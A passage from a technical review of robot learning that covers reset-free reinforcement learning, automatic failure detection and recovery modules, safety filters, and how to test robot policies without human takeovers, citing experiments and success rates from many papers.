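If a robot could reset its own workspace, it could collect training data day and night. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, examined how much human effort this saves. In the approach they studied, a policy learns from demonstrations, attempts the task by itself and then retrains with its successful attempts added to the data. They ran robots this way for over 100 hours and carried out more than 10,000 evaluations on physical robots.

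The team spent much of its effort finding tasks a robot could practice unattended. It considered folding laundry, then narrowed this to folding a single sock. After 250 demonstrations, the policy succeeded about 30 percent of the time. The team also needed software to recognize a folded sock, but a classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labeled attempts was still wrong in 10 to 20 percent of cases.

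The researchers switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where success was easy to detect. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt got caught under the hook or fell out of reach, so they tied a string to it that the robot could use to pull it back. The success rate of an unchanged policy also dropped over several hundred attempts in a day and recovered after the mitt lay still for several hours, probably because handling gradually deformed it. For the main experiments on physical robots, they used two rigid objects, a roll of tape to hang on a hook and a nut to place on a peg.

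Mirchandani and colleagues estimate that a robot requires significant human monitoring even if its resets fail only 1 percent of the time. At that rate, half of all unattended runs would stop within 69 attempts.

The data collected this way had mixed value. On the tape task, a policy trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded 44 percent of the time. Adding 40 successful autonomous attempts raised the success rate to 55 percent, but adding 320 raised it to only 46 percent. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations and no autonomous data reached 80 percent. The team concludes that collecting a few more demonstrations is usually a better use of people's time. The nut task is an exception. Doubling the demonstrations from 50 to 100 raised success from 44 to 53 percent, while adding 100 autonomous successes to the original 50 demonstrations raised it to 58 percent. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so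 the difference between 53 and 58 percent could be chance.

Newer systems need less human work for resets. *AutoEval* (2025), which tests policies automatically, uses a learned policy to put the objects back. For more accurate results, a person can spend one to two minutes per 50 trials discarding trials with failed resets and correcting the success labels. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents restore the scene by running a series of programmed movements. For tasks that require precise contact, they place the robot at the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before it inserts a pin. This saves labor and concentrates practice where the robot needs it, but the policy still gets help, because a robot that always starts with the pin above the hole never practices bringing it there.

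## Learning without human resets

In reset-free learning, a robot practices continuously, and people rarely or never reset the scene between attempts. Most methods train the robot to restore the scene itself or to keep practicing from whatever state it has left the scene in, and some use a second machine to reset it. These methods can save labor, and they might also produce policies that cope better without help, because the robot has to practice in the messes it makes.

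### A second policy that undoes the task

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning the robot and its objects to the starting arrangement. The reset policy's critic also serves as a safety check:

1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The reset critic estimates Q_reset(s, a), which is high if the reset policy could still restore the scene after that action.
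3. If the estimate is below a threshold Q_min, the robot doesn't perform the action, and the reset policy takes over.
4. Otherwise the forward policy continues until its time is up, and then the reset policy takes its turn.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, a person resets the scene.

Suppose a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Without discounting, Q_reset is then the probability that the reset will succeed, and a threshold of 0.4 blocks any action that leaves less than a 40 percent chance of a successful reset. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without increasing the number of steps the robot needed to solve the task.

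The team's larger experiments were also in simulation. On a task of pushing a puck to a target, the method learned somewhat more slowly than standard training but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. Allowing four reset attempts in a row instead of one cut manual resets on the puck task by another factor of 2.5, but the reward fell by up to 25 percent. If the puck is out of reach, extra attempts only keep the robot stuck for longer.

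The reset policy also keeps the robot from staying at its goal. In one task, the robot had to swing a ball up into a cup. Without a reset policy, it kept the ball in the cup after getting it there and never learned to catch a ball hanging below. It learned the catch when it had a reset policy, without manual resets.

The safety check is least reliable early in training, because the reset critic can't detect a dangerous state until the robot has been in a similar one. The check also keeps the outcomes of risky actions out of the training data, as an operator does by stepping in early. Nothing blocks those actions if the robot is later deployed without the check, so engineers would have to keep it running in deployment or test the forward policy without it.

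### One task as the reset for another

A single policy that can undo everything is hard to learn when a robot hand keeps dropping things. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) splits the work into several tasks that lead into each other. Each task has its own policy, critic and reward. A person writes a task graph, a set of rules for choosing the next task based on the current state.

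A four-fingered hand on a robot arm had to turn a three-pronged object in its palm. When the object was off to one side of the table, the robot practiced pushing it to the center. From there it practiced picking the object up, then flipping it into the palm, and finally turning it. If the object fell at any point, the robot went back to pushing and picking it up, so a drop that would otherwise have required a person gave the robot practice at the earlier tasks.

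After about 60 hours without human intervention, the robot successfully turned the object about 70 percent of the time. In another experiment, it learned in about 25 hours to pick up a pipe and insert it into a hose attachment on a wall, and the insertion succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The team simplified both problems by scripting the arm's position during the pickup, and also froze the fingers during the insertion.

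The tests started each policy from states that the preceding tasks tend to leave the object in, so the success rates are more relevant to continuous work than rates measured from a tidy scene. But the approach depends on a graph of tasks in which success at one leaves a usable start for the next, and on the object staying within reach.

### Starting close to the goal

Returning all the way to the start is not always the best use of practice time. In one experiment in *Leave no Trace*, the forward policy removes a peg from a hole and the reset policy inserts it again. At first, the safety check stopped the removal just outside the hole, so the reset policy had to move the peg only a short distance. As the reset policy improved, the check allowed the peg to move further away. A policy that always practiced insertion from outside the hole never learned the task.

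Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, turned this accidental ordering into a rule. Their method, VaPRL, has the robot move to a chosen state before each attempt at a goal g. That state is

C(g) = the state s with the smallest d(s) for which V(s, g) ≥ ε

Here d(s) is the distance from the usual starting position, V(s, g) is the critic's estimate of how well the policy can reach the goal from s, and ε is a threshold. The candidates come from demonstrations or from the robot's own earlier data.

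Suppose a robot is learning to close a door. It succeeds 90 percent of the time when the door is 10 degrees open, 60 percent at 30 degrees and 20 percent at 60 degrees. If ε corresponds to a 50 percent chance of success, the robot first moves the door to 30 degrees and practices from there. As the policy improves, the starting angle increases until it reaches the angle used in the test.

In simulation, VaPRL used 500 times fewer resets than standard training on a door-closing task, and 1,000 times fewer on tasks that involved moving a mug or lifting an object with a robot hand. It used fewer than 20 resets in total. It matched a policy that had a reset before every attempt on the door task and outperformed it on the mug task, although both learned from the same demonstrations with the same basic algorithm.

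To find out why, the team ran a version of the mug experiment in which the simulator placed the robot directly in the starting states each method selected. VaPRL's states still led to better results. The advantage therefore came at least partly from where practice began, and a person resetting the scene could gain that benefit by choosing starting positions the same way.

### Doing and undoing from camera images

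Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, brought this kind of practice to a physical arm that learned from two cameras. Their system, MEDAL++, trains one policy to do a task and another to undo it. The second policy earns reward for reaching any state that resembles one from the human demonstrations, even if it doesn't restore the original scene, so the next attempt may start near the goal or far from it.

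The reward comes from a classifier, C, that is trained to distinguish demonstration states from states the robot reached by itself. The reward in state s is −log(1 − C(s)), which is high when the state looks like part of a demonstration. A second classifier rewards the forward policy for states that look like the end of a demonstration, so nobody has to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

The robot practiced each task for 10 to 30 hours. The team compared the result with behavioral cloning on the task's demonstrations, using 50 trials for each figure.

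| Task | Behavioral cloning | After practice with MEDAL++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp a cube, familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp a cube, unfamiliar positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Insert a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

Both columns show the best of several saved versions, so the figures are probably a little too high. The improvement on the cube is largest in positions the demonstrations didn't cover. The demonstrations all started from a narrow range of positions, and the robot went well outside that range during practice.

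The policies also learned to try again. When the cloned policy missed the cloth, it often continued the memorized movement with an empty gripper. After practice, the policy went back for another grasp. On the peg task, it kept trying to insert the peg until it went in.

The robot still needed people to reset the scene. The team did this during the first half hour to give the robot varied data, and then about once an hour on average, or roughly 10 to 30 more times per task, although the robot also ran for several hours at a time on its own. Some of these later resets were needed even though no object was lost, because the robot got stuck in a position it could have escaped if it had explored more.

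### Asking for a reset only when stuck

A person who comes by once an hour to reset the robot may arrive too early or far too late. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) let the robot request a reset during training. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognize irreversible states, from which no sequence of actions can get the robot back to a starting position. The robot asks for a reset when the classifier's estimate that the current state is reversible falls below 0.5.

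A person has to label the classifier's training examples. Once a mug is out of reach, it stays out of reach, so every run has at most one point of no return. The system therefore asks the person to label the middle step of the run, then the middle step of the half that contains the point of no return, and so on. A run of 25,000 steps needs about 15 labels instead of 25,000.

PAINT also changes the critic. An action that leads to an irreversible state gets the fixed value

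(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest possible reward, ε is an optional extra penalty and γ is the discount factor. This is what the action would be worth if the robot received the worst reward forever. Whatever the robot achieves after a person has put the mug back therefore earns that action no false credit.

The experiments were in simulation. PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug and 124 to insert a peg, or about one every 25,000 steps. This was up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed, and the requests became rarer as training went on. MEDAL, the forerunner of MEDAL++, has no rule for requesting resets and used only 10, but it made no meaningful progress. For these two tasks, PAINT uses MEDAL's two policies and adds a critic rule and requests for help, so the comparison suggests that a few dozen well-timed resets can make a large difference.

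This method requires human work besides resets. Xie and colleagues also needed about 1,000 labels for the mug task and 2,100 for the peg task, and they provided 1,000 examples of irreversible states at the start of the mug task. In a simpler maze task, requesting labels only when the classifier's output was uncertain cut the number of labels from about 3,000 to fewer than 100.

Wrong labels do more damage. In the maze, the robot could fall into trenches it couldn't leave. When a fifth of the labels for trench states were wrongly marked "reversible", the robot succeeded about 60 percent of the time, even though the system took a majority vote over ten neighboring states. If a new kind of trap first appears late in training, the classifier may also treat it as harmless, and the robot then stays stuck without asking for help.

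### A vision-language model that picks the next task

In *Find Something You Can't Do* (September 2026), Fang, Li and colleagues returned to multi-task practice. They argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn, so their system, FIND, looks for a task that is possible in the scene as it is.

The workspace held two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The eight tasks came in four pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer. Each round of practice went like this:

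1. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at a picture of the table and identifies which of the eight tasks are possible.
2. The software picks one of them at random, favoring tasks with a low success rate p over the last 20 attempts. Each task's weight is 1 − p, with a small minimum so that no task disappears from practice.
3. The robot attempts the task.
4. The vision-language model compares pictures from before and after the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. The verdict becomes the reward and updates p.
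5. The next round starts from whatever scene the attempt left behind.

If only two tasks are possible, and the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time at closing the drawer and 40 percent at hanging the mug, it practices hanging the mug six times out of seven. In separate checks, the vision-language model chose feasible tasks in 96 of 100 scenes and judged all 100 attempts correctly.

The robot's main policy, the vision-language-action model π0.5, stayed fixed. A smaller policy learned corrections to the main policy's actions, and the robot used a correction only when the critic predicted it would help. Over five training runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55 to 71.9 percent.

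In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to repair the scene 30 times. An object had fallen into an awkward position in 21 cases, objects were hard to separate in seven, and something was out of the arm's reach in only two. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. If each attempt carried the same risk of needing help, half of all unattended runs would stop within 11 attempts, or about nine minutes.

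The robot could in principle have recovered from most of these scenes. Fang, Li and colleagues explain that the main policy had seen few similar scenes in training and wasn't good at recovering from them. Each time a person repaired a scene, the robot lost a chance to practice recovery in a situation where it most needed to learn it.

### A robot teacher that gradually lets go

A humanoid that falls may break before anyone can reset it. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) attached a 56-centimeter humanoid to a robot arm with elastic ropes. The system detects a fall from the humanoid's tilt or its pull on the arm, and the arm lifts it for the next attempt. While the humanoid walks on a treadmill, the arm follows its horizontal movements and supports some of its weight. In the main experiment, the arm sank by two centimeters over 50,000 steps, reducing this support to nearly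 zero.

Twenty minutes of practice doubled the walking speed of a policy trained in simulation. In a separate task, the humanoid hung from the arm and learned from scratch to swing back and forth in 15 minutes. It learned fastest when the arm amplified its swings for part of the training and then kept still.

To test what happens when the support never fades, the team also trained some walking policies with the arm always high, which gave strong support, and others with the arm always low. The table compares them at a fixed treadmill speed, with the arm low in every test.

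| Arm during practice | Sideways tilt | Forward tilt | Vertical force on the arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No practice on the treadmill | 6.3° | 3.7° | 3.7 N |
| Always high | 8.7° | 7.2° | 2.4 N |
| Always low | 11.4° | 6.4° | 3.2 N |
| Gradually lowered | 5.3° | 3.0° | 1.0 N |

With the arm always high, the reward rose very quickly in training but collapsed when the team lowered the arm for evaluation. Hu and colleagues explain that the policy had exploited the support. With the arm always low, the humanoid fell often at first and produced poor data. The policy trained with gradually decreasing support did best on every measure in the table.

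This is rare direct evidence from a physical robot that constant help can produce a policy that does badly when the help is reduced. The experiment also compares fading help with constant help, which is still missing for operator takeovers. But physical support differs from a takeover because it changes the forces on the robot while the policy is still in control. Each condition had three training runs, and the results varied enough that the order of the middle rows is uncertain. The humanoid also stayed attached to the arm during the tests, so they don't show how well it walks without any support.

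### Less labor, or better recovery?

The experiments on physical robots reduced the human work between attempts. In FIND's six-hour run, a person repaired the scene after about 7 percent of attempts instead of resetting it after every one. MEDAL++ collected about 300,000 steps per task. With standard resets every 200 to 1,000 steps, that would have taken 300 to 1,500 resets.

Some of the saved work reappears before practice begins.

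| System | What people prepared | Human help during practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-task learning (Gupta and colleagues) | A task graph, a reward for each task, motion tracking | None in runs of about 60 and 25 hours |
| MEDAL++ (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues) | 50 demonstrations of each task and 50 of undoing it | Resets in the first half hour, then about one an hour |
| FIND (Fang, Li and colleagues) | 400 demonstrations, a list of tasks and rules for when each is possible | 30 scene repairs in six hours |
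| Robot-Trains-Robot (Hu and colleagues) | A second robot, a force sensor, a treadmill and a support schedule for each task | "Minimal", by the team's account |

The amount of human time a robot takes up also depends on when it needs help. One repair every 12 minutes may take only seconds, but someone has to stay near the robot. If the robot needed the same total amount of help in a single visit at the end of the day, that person could do other work.

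The evidence for better recovery is weaker. The best of it comes from MEDAL++, whose policies retried failed grasps and handled cubes in unfamiliar positions. But they were compared with a policy that had never practiced, and reinforcement learning with human resets might have taught the same retries, especially if the person had put the objects in varied places. FIND's results have a similar limitation, because the team compared the trained policy with the policy it started from and with reduced versions of the system.

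Simulations provide more direct evidence. VaPRL matched or beat training with frequent resets on two tasks, but those tests began from the usual starting positions and didn't measure recovery. Wu and colleagues tested pick-and-place policies in a continuing run, and rarer resets helped. It is therefore reasonable to expect physical robots to benefit too, but experiments with these systems haven't yet shown that.

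A direct test would adapt the matched-training design by training one policy with human resets and the other without. Researchers would then test both policies from ordinary starts, after staged failures, and in a long run in which nobody clears the table. They could also train a third policy with human resets to the same range of positions that the reset-free robot reached, to find out whether varied starting positions explain any difference.

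Such a test also has to specify which policies the robot keeps. In multi-task learning, the ability to recover from a drop comes partly from the policies for pushing the object to the center and picking it up. If engineers deploy only the policy that turns the object in the palm, the robot loses that ability. The retries in MEDAL++ are more useful here because they are part of the policy that does the task.

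### Tasks a robot can't undo

With these methods, a robot can learn to avoid permanent mistakes, such as knocking a cup off a table, but tasks that require a permanent change, such as slicing a cucumber, are harder to handle. PAINT's critic gives the lowest value to any action that leads to an irreversible state, so it would rate a perfect slice below a failed attempt that leaves the cucumber whole, and the policy would learn not to cut.

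The safety check in *Leave no Trace* would have much the same effect. In one grid world, the robot could reach either of two goals but could return from only one. The forward policy did not favor either goal, and the reset critic kept blocking the way to the one the robot couldn't return from. This is useful when the robot has another way to succeed, but with a cucumber it has none.

Several methods for learning without human resets assume that the robot can avoid getting permanently stuck. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that it can get back from at least one of the states with the highest reward. Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy never enters an irreversible state, and note that the robot would otherwise need a reset after every successful attempt. VaPRL assumes that the robot can undo everything, and the VaPRL paper suggests adding walls around a workspace to keep objects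 within reach. FIND relies on pairs of tasks that reverse each other, and Fang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not extend to tasks that don't set up further practice.

A robot could still practice the repeatable parts of a permanent task, such as fetching the cucumber and positioning the knife. For the cut itself, it needs demonstrations, simulation or a supply of fresh cucumbers. If people supply fresh cucumbers, their work grows as the policy improves. If the robot made 456 attempts, as in FIND's six-hour run, and sliced the cucumber in 20 percent of them, it would use about 91 cucumbers. At 80 percent, it would use about 365, and someone would have to restock the table four times as often.

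## Automatic recovery and calls for help in place of a standby operator

Learning without human resets saves work between attempts, but someone may still have to watch the attempts themselves. A standby operator notices trouble, fixes it and keeps the robot from doing damage. Four parts can divide up this job:

- A detector estimates whether the attempt is failing, based on camera images, the policy's planned actions or a critic.
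- A recovery behavior brings the robot back to a state from which the policy can continue.
- A safe stop leaves the robot somewhere it can wait without causing harm.
- A call brings in a person who was busy with something else, much as PAINT requests a reset.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with all four, running on two-armed robots that pack pencil boxes, stack rings and handle mahjong tiles. Every ten seconds, a vision-language model compares recent pictures with the starting scene. If a ring has caught on the tip of its peg, for example, the robot returns to its home pose and a separate recovery policy has up to 50 seconds to fix the problem. If that fails or no trained recovery fits, a display at the station turns red and an operator takes over. One operator can cover four stations this way. In a 14-minute session, human control took up 11 percent of the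 stations' combined time.

How quickly the person has to respond depends on whether the robot can stop safely and wait. A robot arm can often hold still above a table until help comes, but a humanoid in mid-stride can't. *Physical AI* defines lead time as the interval between an alarm and the failure. An operator who is already watching may need only about two seconds, but someone in another room needs much longer. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes the requirement that early warnings allow for the time a user needs to adjust. The safe stop also has to work when other parts fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that monitors can fail too, and that local protection must stay available when remote services are unavailable.

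### Heading for a remembered state

In *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an automatic module does much of the operator's work during HIL-SERL training:

1. A critic, trained beforehand on successful and failed attempts, estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion.
2. The module turns the last eight changes in this value into a risk score, which rises when progress stalls or reverses.
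3. When the predicted risk passes a threshold, the module searches a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation. Each entry pairs such a situation with a higher-value state that the robot reached later in the same attempt.
4. A recovery policy takes the higher-value state as its goal and produces eight actions towards it.
5. The operator can still take over in unsafe or unfamiliar situations.

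The risk score is

R = (1 − V) Σᵢ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

where V is the current value and ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, for i from 0 to 7. The expected progress of 0.005 per step is the pace of an attempt that takes 200 steps. Adding up several steps keeps the module from reacting to every brief dip, such as when the robot is lining up a part.

The team tested the module on five tasks with a physical arm, including inserting a memory card and folding a towel. The average success rate was 88 percent, compared with 81 percent for HIL-SERL without the module. Humans controlled the arm for 14.6 percent of time steps during training with the module and 34.3 percent without it. The paper's headline figures of 8.6 percent more success and 57 percent fewer human interventions are relative changes. With 100 test attempts per method, the 7-percentage-point difference in success could be due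 to chance, although the version with the module did better on all five tasks. The fall in human control is much larger, but the human share excludes steps in which the module overrode the policy.

The published algorithm runs the module during training episodes. In describing the problem, Deng and colleagues also have the module override the policy "at deployment", but they don't specify whether it was active in the final tests. The 88 percent could therefore be the success rate of the policy alone or of the policy and module together.

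HIL-SERL also learns from the automatic recoveries, so rescue by a module carries the same risk of false credit as rescue by an operator.

### An automatic alarm for a human operator

*AutoIntervene* automates the decision to take over from the policy, but a human operator must still be at the controls to make the corrections. The operator uses a second pair of arms that mirror the robot's, so a correction can begin immediately.

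Five times a second, *AutoIntervene* searches the training data for moments that resemble the current camera images. It then compares the actions recorded at those moments with the ones the policy proposes. One score measures how familiar the scene looks, and another measures how unusual the proposed actions are.

The team calibrates all the thresholds without examples of failure. It sets aside six successful demonstrations, calculates both scores for the current policy on them, and sets each trigger threshold to reject the worst 5 percent of these checks. Two rejections in a row hand control to the operator. The thresholds for returning control are stricter and reject the worst 30 percent on each score, which helps prevent control from switching rapidly back and forth.

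The 5 percent applies to single checks, and a 20-second attempt contains 100 of them, so we can't infer from it how many attempts will have a false alarm. The team measured this separately on a lid-opening task. In ten attempts, they moved the box by 5 centimeters to make the policy's grasp fail, and in another ten they left it alone. The table compares *AutoIntervene* with LazyDAgger and with RND-DAgger, which asks for help when the scene looks unfamiliar.

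| Trigger | Missed failures | Undisturbed attempts with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoIntervene | 0% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 60% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger | 20% | 90% |

Even with no errors in ten attempts, the true rate of either error could be as high as about 26 percent. The test also covers only one task and one kind of disturbance.

After two rounds on seven tasks, policies trained this way succeeded in 80.0 percent of attempts without takeovers, up from 30.9 percent at the start. Policies trained with takeovers that the operator timed manually reached 68.6 percent and needed 180 seconds of operator control per task, compared with 123 seconds for the first group.

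A good trigger matters even more when the person isn't watching, since nobody will notice a failure it misses. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compared triggers in a driving simulator. One based on the policy's uncertainty often called for help on a straight road, and another gave no warning when the car in front suddenly turned. The paper's own method, AIM, learns to predict where the policy's action would differ from the expert's. With 2,000 steps of expert help, policies trained with AIM succeeded alone in 82 percent of tests, compared with 58 and 60 percent for the two uncertainty-based methods. The experts were computer programs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a person takes a minute to respond.

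### Returning to a checkpoint

In *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026), the robot recovers without human help. Its policy repeatedly plans a short series of movements, and a detector measures how much each new plan differs from the one made a step earlier. A sudden change often means something unexpected has happened. The detector raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a level that only 0.1 percent of frames exceeded in ten successful attempts.

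When the alarm goes off, the arm returns to its position at a recent checkpoint, such as the moment after a completed grasp. The robot discards its old plan, and the policy tries again. A vision-language model chose the kinds of checkpoint beforehand from videos of the demonstrations.

On six physical tasks, the detector caught 92 percent of failures on average and raised a false alarm in 2 percent of successful attempts. It missed half of the failures in towel folding, where the policy's plans vary a lot even when nothing is going wrong. The team also replaced the detector and the recovery behavior, one at a time. In the disturbed attempts, a person moved objects or reopened drawers until part of the task failed.

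| | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| With Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Another detector, same checkpoints | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Same detector, rewinding only until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Where the robot returned to mattered more than which detector it used. Rewinding only until the alarm cleared left the arm on the path that had just led to failure. But returning to a checkpoint moves only the arm, and moving it there directly assumes that nothing is in the way.

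### What missed failures and false alarms cost

The arithmetic of the assistance gap also applies to a module. As before, p is the policy's success rate alone, c is the fraction of coming failures that are caught, and f is the fraction of would-be successes that are interrupted, here by false alarms. After an alarm, the recovery behavior leads to success with probability r if the attempt was failing and s if it wasn't. The autonomous success rate of the robot with its module is then

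p + (1 − p)cr − pf(1 − s)

If the robot calls a person whenever recovery doesn't work, the share of attempts with a call is

(1 − p)c(1 − r) + pf(1 − s)

Take 1,000 attempts with p = 0.8, r = 0.7 and s = 0.9.

| Detector | Failures missed | False alarm rate | Successes without a person | Calls | Failures without an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Insensitive | 50% | 0% | 870 | 30 | 100 |
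| Balanced | 10% | 5% | 922 | 58 | 20 |
| Oversensitive | 5% | 30% | 909 | 81 | 10 |
| Balanced, but every alarm is a call | 10% | 5% | 760 | 220 | 20 |

Compared with the balanced detector, the oversensitive one catches ten more failures, and the robot recovers from seven of them. But it spoils 20 more attempts that would have succeeded. It could still be the better choice if an unnoticed failure might start a fire. Without the recovery behavior (last row), the robot would call for help almost four times as often, and 40 of those calls would interrupt attempts that were going well.

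False alarms matter more as the policy improves. If the policy succeeds 98 percent of the time, the balanced detector raises 49 false alarms per 1,000 attempts and only 18 real ones.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a physical robot that packs reels into a tote, its system detected 15 of 18 failures, recovered from 13 of them and raised no false alarms. The three missed failures and two unsuccessful recoveries match the five attempts out of 40 that the robot didn't complete.

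False alarms are more expensive when the robot responds by abandoning the attempt and starting over. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out how many such a robot can afford. In the notation used here, stopping saves effort overall only if the false alarm rate is below

(1 − p)/p × cG/L

where G is the time saved by stopping a failing attempt early and L is the cost of restarting a good one. For one simulated policy, p was 86 percent and the detector caught 88 percent of failures. But it caught them late, so G was worth only 0.09 resets, while L was 1.24 resets. The robot could afford false alarms in 1.0 percent of good attempts, but the actual rate was 7.25 percent. All the failures in this study were attempts that ran out of time. If a failure could break something, stopping it would be worth more and the robot could afford more false alarms.

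The recovery behavior can also do harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed attempts from many saved moments, with and without a fixed routine that backed the arm away. For one policy, the routine raised the number of failures with at least one recoverable moment from 14 to 33 out of 66. For a policy weakened with added noise, it lowered the number from 51 to 41 out of 87.

When a module acts on its alarms, the log doesn't show which ones were needless, and the same is true of an operator's takeovers. Engineers can measure the false alarm rate by recording alarms for a while without letting the module act.

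### Does dependence move from the operator to the module?

If a policy always trains with a module that rescues it, it may not learn to work without that module. The clearest evidence comes from safety filters, which replace a dangerous action before the robot performs it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), a policy trained in simulation with such a filter collided in 98.3 percent of episodes once the filter was removed. A policy trained with a different learning algorithm collided in only 8.0 percent. When the policies were also trained to imitate the filtered actions, neither collided in the setting they had trained in.

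This dependence does no harm if the filter is always running. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy if it is trained and deployed with an ideal filter, which prevents every safety violation and restricts the robot no more than necessary. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) treats such dependence as acceptable if the filter also runs during evaluation. The policies in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keep their training filter at deployment and learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. But the 2025 proof doesn't cover an imperfect detector, such as one that misses half of the failures in towel folding.

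A robot with a recovery module therefore needs two scores, one with the module and one without. The score with the module counts as the robot's autonomous success rate only if the module ships with the robot. If the module stays in the laboratory, it has the same role as a standby operator, and customers will get the performance of the policy alone. The score without the module also matters if the module runs on a remote server, because the robot will have only its policy when the connection fails.

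In Recova's tests, over 80 attempts on four tasks, the policies succeeded 77.5 percent of the time alone and 87.5 percent with recovery skills. This 10-point difference measures how much the skills help, but like an assistance gap, it isn't evidence of dependence. The policies in *Rewind-IL* gained 13 points from the module, even though they had finished training before they ever ran with it and so can't have learned to depend on it. Testing for dependence would require the matched-training test, with the module in place of the operator.

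Comparing the same starting conditions with and without the module also shows where it does harm. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) did this in simulation with a filter that could predict outcomes exactly. The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, but in each comparison it also turned up to seven otherwise safe episodes unsafe. A module can also prevent failures without completing the task. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a filter cut one policy's failures from 44 to 15 percent. Most of the prevented failures became unfinished attempts, which rose from 4 to 28 percent, while success rose only from 52 to 57 percent.

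## Testing a robot with nobody ready to take over

A robot may get help from an operator, from a person who tidies the table or from a recovery module. To find out what it can do without that help, engineers have to take the help away and count successes. The test goes like this:

1. Fix the policy, along with any module that will ship with the robot, before seeing any test results.
2. Write down what counts as success and how long an attempt may last.
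3. Draw starting states that the policy hasn't trained on.
4. Disable takeovers. A person may stop the robot to prevent damage, but a stopped attempt counts as a failure.
5. Record every reset, every stop and every time a person touches the robot or its objects.
6. Report all the attempts.

Choosing which version of a policy to report after testing makes the policy look better than it is. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three saved versions of each policy in 20 trials per task, reported the best one, and acknowledges that this raises the success rates. If all three versions succeed half the time, the best score among them will average about 59 percent.

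Vague criteria also leave room for bias. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, then set the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of the three observers called this a failure and one called it a success. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a system whose success rate can change by nearly 20 percentage points depending on which of two definitions of success is applied to the same attempts.

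A time limit determines how long a robot may keep retrying. Ankile and colleagues set theirs at roughly three times the median length of a successful attempt, or 40 to 57 seconds on their physical tasks, and did not change it afterward.

Yin and colleagues kept an operator nearby who could stop the robot in an emergency but couldn't steer it. A nervous operator may stop attempts that would have succeeded, so the results should include the number of stops. With 35 successes and 2 stops in 50 attempts, the success rate is 70 percent if both stopped attempts would have failed and 74 percent if both would have succeeded.

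The log should also record different kinds of help separately. *Physical AI* counts an attempt with a takeover as assisted even if the policy finishes the task by itself, and distinguishes steering the robot from moving an object by hand.

### Shared starts and anonymous policies

Ankile and colleagues had an operator's takeovers on record from data collection, but they ran separate tests without takeovers. They give four reasons:

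- Every policy faces the same starting states, so the team can compare policies start by start.
- Evenly spread starting states give a more precise average than random ones, and the states chosen for collection were harder than usual.
- The test attempts train the critic and show where the next round of collection should begin.
- Counting takeovers as failures would overstate the failure rate.

On the pen and nut tasks, each round of testing used 50 new starting states. For each one, a diagram showed the operator where to place the objects, and every policy then ran from that arrangement under an anonymous label. The labels changed for each starting state, and the team matched them to policies only after the session. This procedure kept the operator from favoring a policy and spread changes in lighting or motor temperature across all of them.

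Test states are no longer useful once the robot has learned from them. On the nut task, the final critic had trained on attempts that started from the states used in an earlier final-round test, so the team retested all three policies from 50 new states.

Running the policies in turn within one session matters because small changes in the surroundings can make a policy fail. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four arrangements of the shirt. After the laboratory was reorganized, it failed in all 8 attempts from those arrangements. If the reorganization had made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time. If the team had recorded assisted attempts before the change and unassisted ones after it, the drop would have looked like a large assistance gap.

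### How much a score can prove

A policy that succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts has a measured success rate p̂ of 90 percent. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result:

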